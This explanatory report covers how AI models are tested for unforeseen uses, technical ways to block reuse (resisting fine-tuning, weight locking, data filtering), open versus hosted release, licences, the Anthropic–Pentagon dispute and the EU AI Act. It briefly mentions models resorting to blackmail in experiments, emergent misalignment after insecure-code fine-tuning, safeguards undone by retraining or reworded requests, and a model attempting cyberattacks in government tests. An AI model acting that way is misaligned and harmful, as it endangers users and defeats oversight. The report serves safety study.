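A cucumber grader has a limited range of inputs, but people ask a general language model about almost anything. Developers can't draw 1,000 random cases from its future uses because no list of those uses exists. Instead, they test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and hope the scores predict how useful it will be.

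A test is valid for a use if it measures what that use requires. Validity is separate from statistical precision. A driving model's error can be measured very precisely on 10,000 recorded scenes, but ChauffeurNet's imitation-only version had the lower error and drove worse. A high score on medical exam questions is evidence that a model knows medicine. But a patient with chest pain also needs the model to ask about symptoms they forgot to mention, which an exam that supplies all the symptoms does not test.

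Many uses require a model to be right every time, which ordinary scores do not measure. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 54% chance of getting 20 right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built at Google, that measures this kind of consistency on questions people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam.

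The benchmark has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most forgiving score and the strictest one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

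The best models could therefore do these tasks, but not reliably. This is a good reason to be wary of demonstrations, in which people usually show the attempt that worked. GPT-6 Astra's painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was its fifth attempt.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Someone who wants to use a language model to count pills or inspect fruit could learn more from these results than from a score in advanced mathematics.

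*Humanity's First Exam* has its own validity problems. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. The questions are therefore harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions, so 85.8% does not estimate how often a model is consistent in daily use. The benchmark also leaves out tools and long tasks. A model might count better if it could write a program, or do worse if an early mistake affected 50 later steps.

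### Testing when the use is still unknown

Developers can test for broad abilities that many uses share, such as reading a picture correctly or following instructions. A bad result is often informative even about uses nobody considered when writing the test. For example, a model that can't reliably count mugs is a poor choice for counting pills.

A good result is less informative, because a model's ability varies so much between tasks. The model that played a toy piano perfectly with robot hands almost never got a dish into the rack, and few people would have guessed this from its other scores. Good conduct varies too. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same score on eight common questions about misalignment could differ widely in deception or discrimination.

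A poor result on a test of whether a model could help someone do harm offers limited reassurance, because it shows only that the testers' methods did not get the model to perform the task. A user with better instructions, more attempts or some fine-tuning may succeed. Language models that did poorly when they controlled a robot arm directly did much better when Berman and colleagues connected them to a network that could already move it.

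Another approach is to predict how well a model will transfer by measuring how far a new use is from its training data. Li and colleagues used this method with some success to predict where misalignment would appear, at least for groups of questions. A warning that a request is unlike anything in training could also be useful while a system is running. But distance is a poor guide to whether the old answers are still correct, as in the case of the pickle maker's cucumbers. Measuring it also requires examples of the new use, so it helps the person who wants to adopt a model more than the developer deciding whether to release it.

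A developer can get those examples from real users through a staged release, which starts with a few users or a small area and expands after the developer has watched for failures. Waymo, for example, sends specialists out in its cars before it carries passengers without a driver. Hospitals can similarly run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, so that the scores can't affect treatment or distort the labels. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the hospitals depended on the alarms to care for patients.

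A small trial will usually miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 uses. Early users may also differ from later ones. People who join a trial of a writing assistant probably want help with writing, and someone may connect it to a robot arm only a year later.

Monitoring can continue after the trial ends, and it is the only method here that can reveal a use nobody imagined. It also exposed the closed-lane problem, which did not appear in the injury figures. California could then restrict freeway driving but still allow the cars on city streets, a more precise response than approving or banning the whole system.

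Monitoring finds failures only after they have happened. That may be acceptable when a system misgrades a cucumber, but not when a car drives into a road crew. Someone also has to recognise the failure. A car in a closed lane is easy to see, but a missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary death from infection unless somebody later checks the scores.

Staged release and monitoring require the developer to control the system, or at least to see what it is doing. Waymo, for example, owns its cars and can update all of them. The developer of a model with open weights can neither control it nor see what it is doing, so any testing for a new use is up to the person who thought of that use.

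## Can a model be built to serve only its intended task?

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, any technical limit on later uses must already be in place. Researchers try to preserve the model's performance on its intended task while making other uses fail or take more work. Some change the finished model, and others remove material from its training data.

### Models that resist a chosen task

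Non-transferable learning, a method from 2022, trains a model to do well on one set of examples and badly on another. The maker of a cucumber-grading model could use it to stop people from grading courgettes with the same model. Training would reward wrong grades for courgettes. It could also push the features the model computes for courgettes away from those it computes for cucumbers, as Deng, Pang and colleagues explain in *SOPHON* (2024).

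The grader would then fail on courgettes. But fine-tuning such a model on a few examples of the blocked task is enough to make it good at that task, so the method works only against people who can't retrain the model or don't try.

In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which are trained to resist being retrained for an unwanted task. During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on that task, measures how well the copy does, and changes the original so that the next copy will do worse. In a small experiment, this largely prevented a version of the early language model BERT from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still identify their professions.

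Deng and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks that classify or generate images. In simplified form, their objective is

minimise over θ: μ × (loss on the intended task) − (loss on the unwanted task after simulated fine-tuning)

where μ sets how much the intended task matters. Suppose μ is 2 and an ordinary model has a loss of 0.30 on cucumbers and, after fine-tuning, 0.40 on courgettes. Its total is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A model with losses of 0.35 and 2.30 has a total of 0.70 − 2.30 = −1.60, so training prefers it, although it is slightly worse at grading cucumbers.

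Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so if it were used in the second term, training could keep lowering the total by making the model more and more wrong about courgettes, and never settle. SOPHON therefore uses other measures of failure. One is the distance between the model's answer and pure guessing, which gives every category the same probability. This distance can't fall below zero, and its slopes shrink as the model approaches guessing.

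Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on six network designs and seven unwanted tasks. Fine-tuning a protected model took at least about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. The developer in effect produced negative transfer on purpose, so SOPHON can at best remove the advantage of starting from the published model.

The developer also has to name each unwanted task in advance and collect examples of it. The protection held against several fine-tuning methods, but the developer can't simulate every method someone might use later. Further training can undo many safeguards developers add to a finished model, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

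Companies may also want such protection for commercial reasons. *Immunizing 3D Gaussian Generative Models Against Unauthorized Fine-Tuning via Attribute-Space Traps* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop people from adapting a company's generator of 3D objects without permission. The generator builds each object from many small coloured blobs. Extra training pushes the blobs towards useless forms, such as thin needles or near-transparency, on the kind of objects an unauthorised user might want. Copies fine-tuned without permission produced much worse shoes, plants and bowls, while the generator kept its quality on authorised objects.

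### Raising the cost of all fine-tuning

A developer who can't predict the unwanted tasks could try to make every adaptation expensive. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, describe a method from Apple that does this for language models. They measure the strength of a lock by its locking factor κ, which has to satisfy the following for any task and any level of performance:

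lowest cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × lowest cost of adapting the original

The compute needed to adapt a model is measured in GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics processor, and includes any failed trial runs. Locking must multiply this compute by at least κ, where κ is above 1. If adapting the original takes 100 GPU-hours and κ is 5, adapting the locked model takes at least 500. Before anyone adapts it, the locked model must also do nearly as well as the original on every task.

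The definition uses the least compute that any method needs, because people will choose the most efficient method they can find. Sakamoto and colleagues assume these people know how the lock works. Anyone with enough compute can rebuild an unlocked model and adapt that instead, so no lock can stop them. If rebuilding takes R GPU-hours and adapting the original takes C, nobody needs more than R + C, so κ can't exceed 1 + R/C. With R at 100,000 and C at 100, the limit is 1,001.

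Simple locks fall far short of that limit. A developer can rescale the numbers in two neighbouring layers so that the output stays the same but training becomes unstable. However, anyone who inspects the layers can see the imbalance and reverse it. A less obvious arrangement is hard to find because the developer has to use gradient descent to search for a model on which gradient descent works badly. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits and never found a good solution, although they knew that some existed.

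Their own method relies on a difference between running a network and training it. When a network runs, the computer can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Training has to keep the results from every layer, because it works backwards through them to find the slopes. A network with many thin layers can therefore need fairly little memory to run but a lot to train.

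A language model is a stack of similar units, each containing a block of ordinary layers. In the smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, each block takes in 1,024 numbers for every token and has about 9.4 million parameters. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each block with 141 thin layers. Each thin layer reduces the 1,024 numbers to 32 and expands them again, which takes 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 weights. Together, the thin layers have about as many parameters as the original block, but training has to store roughly 440,000 intermediate numbers per token for each block. In theory, memory use grows in proportion to 1,024 ÷ 32, or 32 times.

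The researchers first trained each new layer separately to match the output of the block it replaced. They then trained all the new layers together so that the whole model's word probabilities matched those of the original.

They measured how much more it cost to fine-tune the locked models on Wikipedia articles than to bring the original model to each locked model's best result.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
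|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, original model | 40.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| General knowledge test, locked model | 36.8% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Increase in computation for fine-tuning | at least 6.4 times | at least 13.3 times | not measured |
| Increase in time for fine-tuning | up to 109 times | up to 189 times | not measured |

The increase in time is an upper limit because the test used unoptimised software, which slowed the locked model more than the original. The locked models also never matched the originals' best results, however long they trained. These effects are substantial, but they don't establish a value of κ, because they would have to hold for every task and method, including more efficient methods that nobody has tried.

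The lock also makes the model worse. Random guessing scores 25% on the knowledge test, and the largest model lost nearly a third of its lead over that score. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute part of this loss to training the largest model's new layers no more than the smallest model's. Longer training closed the gap for the smallest model on one measure, predicting Wikipedia text.

Running the locked model also takes longer, even with software written specially for it. The largest model took 2.35 times as long as the original to process texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.22 times as long for texts of 32,768. A version with 35 thin layers per block took 1.24 and 1.04 times as long, but making the network shallower also weakens the lock.

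One person could remove the lock and share the unlocked model with everyone else. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that removing the lock would take about as much computation as adding it did, and that it would work best with training data that only the developer has. For the smallest model, adding the lock took about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Pretraining a model of that size on 6 trillion tokens would take about 3,500 times as many. A group without enough computing power to rebuild the model might therefore be able to unlock it.

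The lock slows fine-tuning for harmless users as much as for everyone else. If Koike had started his melon grader from a network with a similar lock, three hours of training could have become almost two weeks. The lock favors people with large budgets, whatever their intentions, and a criminal group may have more money than a melon grower. It also doesn't prevent uses that require no fine-tuning. The language models that learned to control a robot from written notes would still have worked with a lock, though with some loss of speed and ability.

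### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A model has much more trouble with an unwanted task if it never learned the necessary facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could be misused to make weapons. They pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on a full collection of text and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list, about 8% of the collection. A milder filter sent some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

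Measuring what the models had failed to learn was harder than expected. The standard test has four answers to each question, but always choosing the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably decline. They also withstood training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly weakened a safeguard added to a finished model for comparison.

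In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material could be a bigger obstacle than computing time, because other researchers had spent over $200,000 on the relatively harmless documents and questions used in these tests. O'Brien's team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test, possibly by making them familiar with the vocabulary.

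Removing whole documents wastes useful text. A history of a city may contain two sentences on how doctors treated cholera, and a filter for medicine has to keep or discard the entire history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the relevant words. One of their methods leaves the words in the text but takes them out of the loss:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ × ln p_θ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

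Here mₜ is 0 for a word on the unwanted subject and 1 for any other word. In the earlier example "It is Canberra", the three words contributed 0.69, 0.22 and 1.20 to the loss. If m is 0 for "Canberra", only the first two count, and training no longer makes "Canberra" more likely. A stricter method also hides the word from the model, so the model can't use it to predict the words that follow.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects and tried to filter it out while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They calculated that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text equally well with less than a 7,000th of the computation used to train a model filtered with the stricter method, or about a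 30th if whole documents were removed. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

Filtering has had a smaller effect on a leading commercial model. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

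| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version had gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed less than 10 of those points. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed. The uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released one did not, so the cuts made a difference by that measure.

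The timing may explain part of the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was already in the parameters. The subject probably matters more. Someone who has read no medicine can't work out the dose of a drug from biology alone, but a good programmer can find many security flaws just by reading code carefully. Removing that ability would mean removing much of the programming skill people use the model for.

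### Why a subject filter can't limit purposes

People have to find a security flaw before they can either fix or exploit it. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check old software that gets little attention, but a model with weaker hacking skills is less useful for that. Similarly, a model with medical knowledge filtered out would be little help to either a poisoner or a nurse.

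A model may have no information about a user's purpose. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same code and ask it to find flaws. Of these, 990 maintain the program and 10 want to break into it. The model receives the same input from all of them, so it has no basis for helping one group and refusing the other. Refusing everyone stops the 10 attackers but also turns away the 990 maintainers. Better training can't improve this trade-off unless the input contains something that distinguishes the two groups.

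Filtering also removes facts more reliably than habits. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models safer. They suspect this is because a model learns a specialised fact from a few documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This fits the experiments on Gemini, in which deleting the most relevant examples did not eliminate blackmail.

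A user can also supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to use information in the prompt. This is more concerning if the model can combine many passages that the user would not understand than if it only repeats easily found facts, which the user could have read without a model.

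Another approach puts the limit in the data that a model works on. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alters pictures so that only one chosen model can recognise them, using changes that don't affect the output of that model's first layer. Suppose the first layer adds two numbers, and a picture consists of 1 and 2. Changing them to 6 and −3 leaves the sum at 3. Another model's first layer might add the first number to twice the second, so its result would change from 5 to 0.

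The chosen model classified 80.2% of altered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.3% of the originals. Other models fell to about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A hospital could alter scans in the same way before sharing them, so that only an approved diagnostic model can read them. But whoever runs that model could still pass the diagnosis to an insurer.

### Open weights and hosted access

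A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can check who opened an account and what else that person has asked, which is information the model itself lacks. One request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous, but requests from the same account about the software of 50 unrelated companies are much less so. The developer can also use separate programs to check requests and answers, and can block some of them. It can close accounts and change the rules when a new kind of misuse appears.

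Rathi and Radford note that people keep finding easy ways to word requests that get past these checks. A hosted service also requires harmless users to send their data to another company and accept its decisions about what they may do. With open weights, these users can keep the data on their own computers, study how the model works and adapt it to their needs.

AsiaOne points out that the developer of an open model gives up some ability to improve its safeguards later. Constantin adds that nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. An open model can come with separate checking programs, but whoever runs it decides whether to switch them on.

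When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed. The institutes compared it with American models that had their outer safeguards switched off for the comparison. The American models were better at hacking, but the public can use them only with those safeguards on.

Hosting can also make filtering more flexible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without documents on a dangerous subject and keep those documents in a separate library. The company could then let the model consult the library only for users it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. This comes closer than filtering alone to limiting what the model is used for, although the company still has to judge whom to trust. It would achieve less with open weights, because users could give the model any documents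 they had.

The protection that hosting offers also depends on which models people can download elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A company that refuses a dangerous use on its own servers may therefore delay it by only a few months, unless open-model developers limit the same ability before releasing the weights.

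## What can licences and laws do about later uses?

A developer who can't build a limit into a model can still state one in advice, a licence or a contract. Governments can also forbid or restrict a use, whatever the developer wrote.

### Model cards, licences and terms of service

The mildest written limit is a note in the model's documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, listing its intended and out-of-scope uses. Koike could have written on such a card that his sorter had learned only one farm's varieties and grades. That would have warned a mushroom grower, but ignoring the card would not have broken any rule.

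A licence can make the advice a condition of using the model. In 2018, researchers proposed licences that allow any use of a model except for purposes the licence names, such as giving medical advice. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, estimated that about 40,000 collections of software and models had such licences by the end of 2023. These collections included the image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's language model Llama 2. Many of the others were probably adapted versions of a few popular models, because these licences usually require anyone who shares an adapted model to keep the restrictions.

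These conditions are hard to enforce once people have the weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model into a chatbot for military use. Meta's terms prohibited military uses, and the company called this one unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

Courts might not enforce such a licence either. A licence normally works by giving permission for something that copyright law would otherwise forbid. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not protect a model's weights, since a training program produces them, so people may not need permission to copy them. A user who accepted the terms may still have made a contract, but someone who got the file from a friend has not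 accepted any terms.

Henderson and Lemley found many violations of terms restricting how AI models may be used, but no developer that had sued for damages or an order to stop. Some developers had closed users' accounts, which only works if the developer hosts the model. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid, partly because companies can also write terms that obstruct competitors or honest researchers.

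### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract with one known customer is easier to enforce than a public licence, because the supplier knows who is using the model and can withdraw it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

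Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, covers the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department through the court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

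The department wanted to use the models for every purpose the law allows. It also feared that Anthropic might change Claude so it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that this fear was reasonable (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

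Anthropic wanted assurances because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. It has argued in court that the department had no right to punish it for insisting on those assurances. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's request for a rehearing, in which the company objects that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

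Hegseth had also relied on a separate legal power, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that his use of it was illegal because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

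Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither settles whether a court would enforce the two prohibitions. The department could not make Anthropic drop them, but it can buy from a company without such terms, so a developer's refusal keeps only its own model out of a use. The September ruling also creates a problem for any developer who wants to restrict a powerful customer. Anthropic could enforce its terms because it kept control of the model, and the court accepted that control as a reason to exclude the company.

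### A change of purpose under the EU AI Act

A customer who demands "any lawful use" leaves legislators to set the limits. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but it has detailed rules for when someone changes a civilian system's purpose.

The provider has most of the duties under the Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

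The provider's duties depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act bans a few purposes. It classes others as high-risk, either because the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or because Annex III lists its purpose. Annex III includes screening job applicants and pricing life and health insurance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

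A cucumber sorter is not high-risk under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that software used only for quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Driving systems come mainly under separate laws on vehicle approval.

A system can become high-risk without any change to its parameters, if someone starts using it for a purpose on the list. The AI Act's *Article 25* makes another party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

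- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a company buys a program that sorts customers' emails by topic and resells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system.

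The original developer usually still has to help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing the system's known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The July amendment spelled out these duties and added fines for neglecting them. But they don't apply if the original developer has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to make. It discourages careful companies from the new use, and any company that goes ahead anyway has to test the system without help from the original developer, who knows it best.

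CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a harder, hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but a customer's employee uses it to screen CVs. The customer might then become the provider of a high-risk system, even if its management knows nothing about the screening. It is unclear whether Article 25 covers this case, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider has written, and the employee has written nothing. If Article 25 does not cover it, the rule would miss much of the casual reuse that language models make possible.

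Article 25 does not apply yet. The July amendment postponed the main rules for systems on the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company that starts selling a tool for ranking applicants in 2027, before the rules apply, could therefore avoid the duties for years by not significantly changing the design.

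### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Intended purpose is a poor basis for regulating a language model, which people can use for almost anything. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other developers can build into their own systems. The Act distinguishes these models from the AI systems that use them, such as chatbots and recruitment tools.

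According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The provider must also tell developers who build on the model about its intended tasks and acceptable-use policy. This makes it harder for those developers to claim they didn't know about a restriction, but breaking the policy is not in itself a breach of the AI Act.

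The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to things such as public health or security. Its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

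Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model could become the provider of a new one. The European Commission expects this only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains. A fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

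Fine-tuning rarely comes near this threshold. A model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 2 trillion more to reach it. GPT-4o became misaligned on many subjects after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a tiny fraction of that amount. The threshold spares small developers much paperwork, but it measures the amount of training behind a change, which can differ greatly from the change's effect. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

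The threshold does not apply to Article 25, which concerns systems and sets no minimum amount of computation. A company that uses one paragraph of instructions to turn a general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment tool takes on the duties for a high-risk system, even if it has not trained anything.

Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The licence must normally allow any use. According to LexBlog, however, the Commission's guidelines let developers place specific safety restrictions on high-risk uses without losing the exemption, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

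### A depression detector at a job interview

A different approach is to bind a model permanently to the purpose for which people supplied its training data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier call this purpose limitation for models.

In their main example, psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their speech and their medical records to a university hospital. Researchers anonymise the data and train a model to detect depression from a voice. The patients want to improve diagnosis and treatment, but an insurer could run the same model on calls to its hotline, or an employer could run it on job interviews. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with both authors, mentions a company that offers software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices.

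Mistakes also have different consequences in the new setting. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have depression, and the model flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else. It flags 40 people with depression and 190 without, so more than four in five of those flagged do not have it. A doctor would talk to everyone flagged, while an employer might reject them all. The 40 correct results do harm too, because they help the employer discriminate against people with an illness.

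Under the principle of purpose limitation, European data protection law already bars an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. But the principle covers only personal data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier trace the hospital's data to show where the protection ends.

1. The recordings are personal data when the hospital collects them, so the principle applies.
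2. Once the hospital has made the recordings anonymous, the law no longer covers them. It doesn't cover the model's parameters either, if nobody can recover a patient's identity from them.
3. When an employer runs the model on an applicant's voice, the prediction is personal data again. But it concerns the applicant, and the promise about how the hospital would use its recordings was made to the patients.

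The applicant has rights too, but may feel forced to agree to the test to have any chance of the job. People seldom sue in such cases, and it is hard to prove that a hidden score led to a rejection.

The second step is less certain than the example suggests. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to assess each case. Some models therefore fall under data protection law, but a hospital that better protects its patients' identities would have more freedom to pass its model on.

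Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close this gap. The first would allow people to train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model would have to find out those purposes and keep to them, even if the data had since been anonymised. The second would require developers to assess which other uses a model could serve, including uses they don't intend, and to register the model with a public authority if any of those uses were high-risk.

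European law already contains a limited rule of this kind. The European Health Data Space regulation, which opens medical records to researchers, lists permitted and forbidden purposes. The forbidden ones include advertising and decisions on insurance and credit. Patients can also object to the reuse of their records. Ruschemeier doubts this is enough, because a model trained on some people's records can make predictions about anyone, including people who never had the chance to object.

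### Does the AI Act leave a gap?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write on their project's website that no law, including the AI Act, effectively limits the reuse of trained models for other purposes. This claim is now too strong for their own example of job interviews. They wrote their first analysis in January 2024, before the final text of the Act was public.

The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices include recruitment in this ban. They also give a system for detecting depression at work as an example of what remains prohibited, although a company might argue that the ban does not apply because depression is an illness rather than an emotion. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the July amendment did not postpone it.

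A detector that worked from written answers would fall outside this ban, because text is not biometric data. Using it to screen applicants would still be high-risk. The company selling the tool could become responsible in several ways, depending on where it got the model.

| What the company starts with | Why it becomes the provider |
|---|---|
| A research model that was never on the market | It sells the finished screening system under its own name |
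| A system sold for a use that is not high-risk | It changes the purpose to a high-risk one |
| A system already sold as a high-risk medical product | The new purpose counts as a substantial modification |

In the heise online interview, Mühlhoff acknowledges the ban and the high-risk rules but doubts they are enough. He points out that private companies do not generally have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

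The Act does leave part of the gap open. The provider of a high-risk system has to document why its training data was originally collected, but the new purpose does not have to be compatible with the old one. Under Article 25, a company could complete all the paperwork for a text-based detector and then use it on applicants, whatever the volunteers had agreed to. The Act also does not stop the hospital from selling the model, and nobody has to track where it goes. The list of high-risk purposes leaves out others that the patients might object to, such as choosing which advertisements to show people who sound depressed.

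The July amendment goes further in one area by banning systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this ban if the system is intended to create such material. A provider can also break it without that intention if the system, even an ordinary image generator, can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards.

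The European Union applied this ban from 2 December 2026. The safeguards it suggests include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system, since the developer of an open model can do less after release. The test of foreseeable use works here because everyone agrees on what the forbidden output is. The test would be much harder to apply to the depression detector, which produces the same score for a doctor and an employer.

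### Objections to purpose limitation

Much useful research depends on reusing data and models in ways nobody planned. Koike's melon grader began with ImageNet, whose makers collected its pictures for research on recognising objects. If Koike had wanted to sell the grader, a strict reading of the proposal could have stopped him, even though selling it would have harmed nobody in the pictures. A looser reading, in which the purpose is "recognising objects", would have allowed the grader but also a system for recognising targets.

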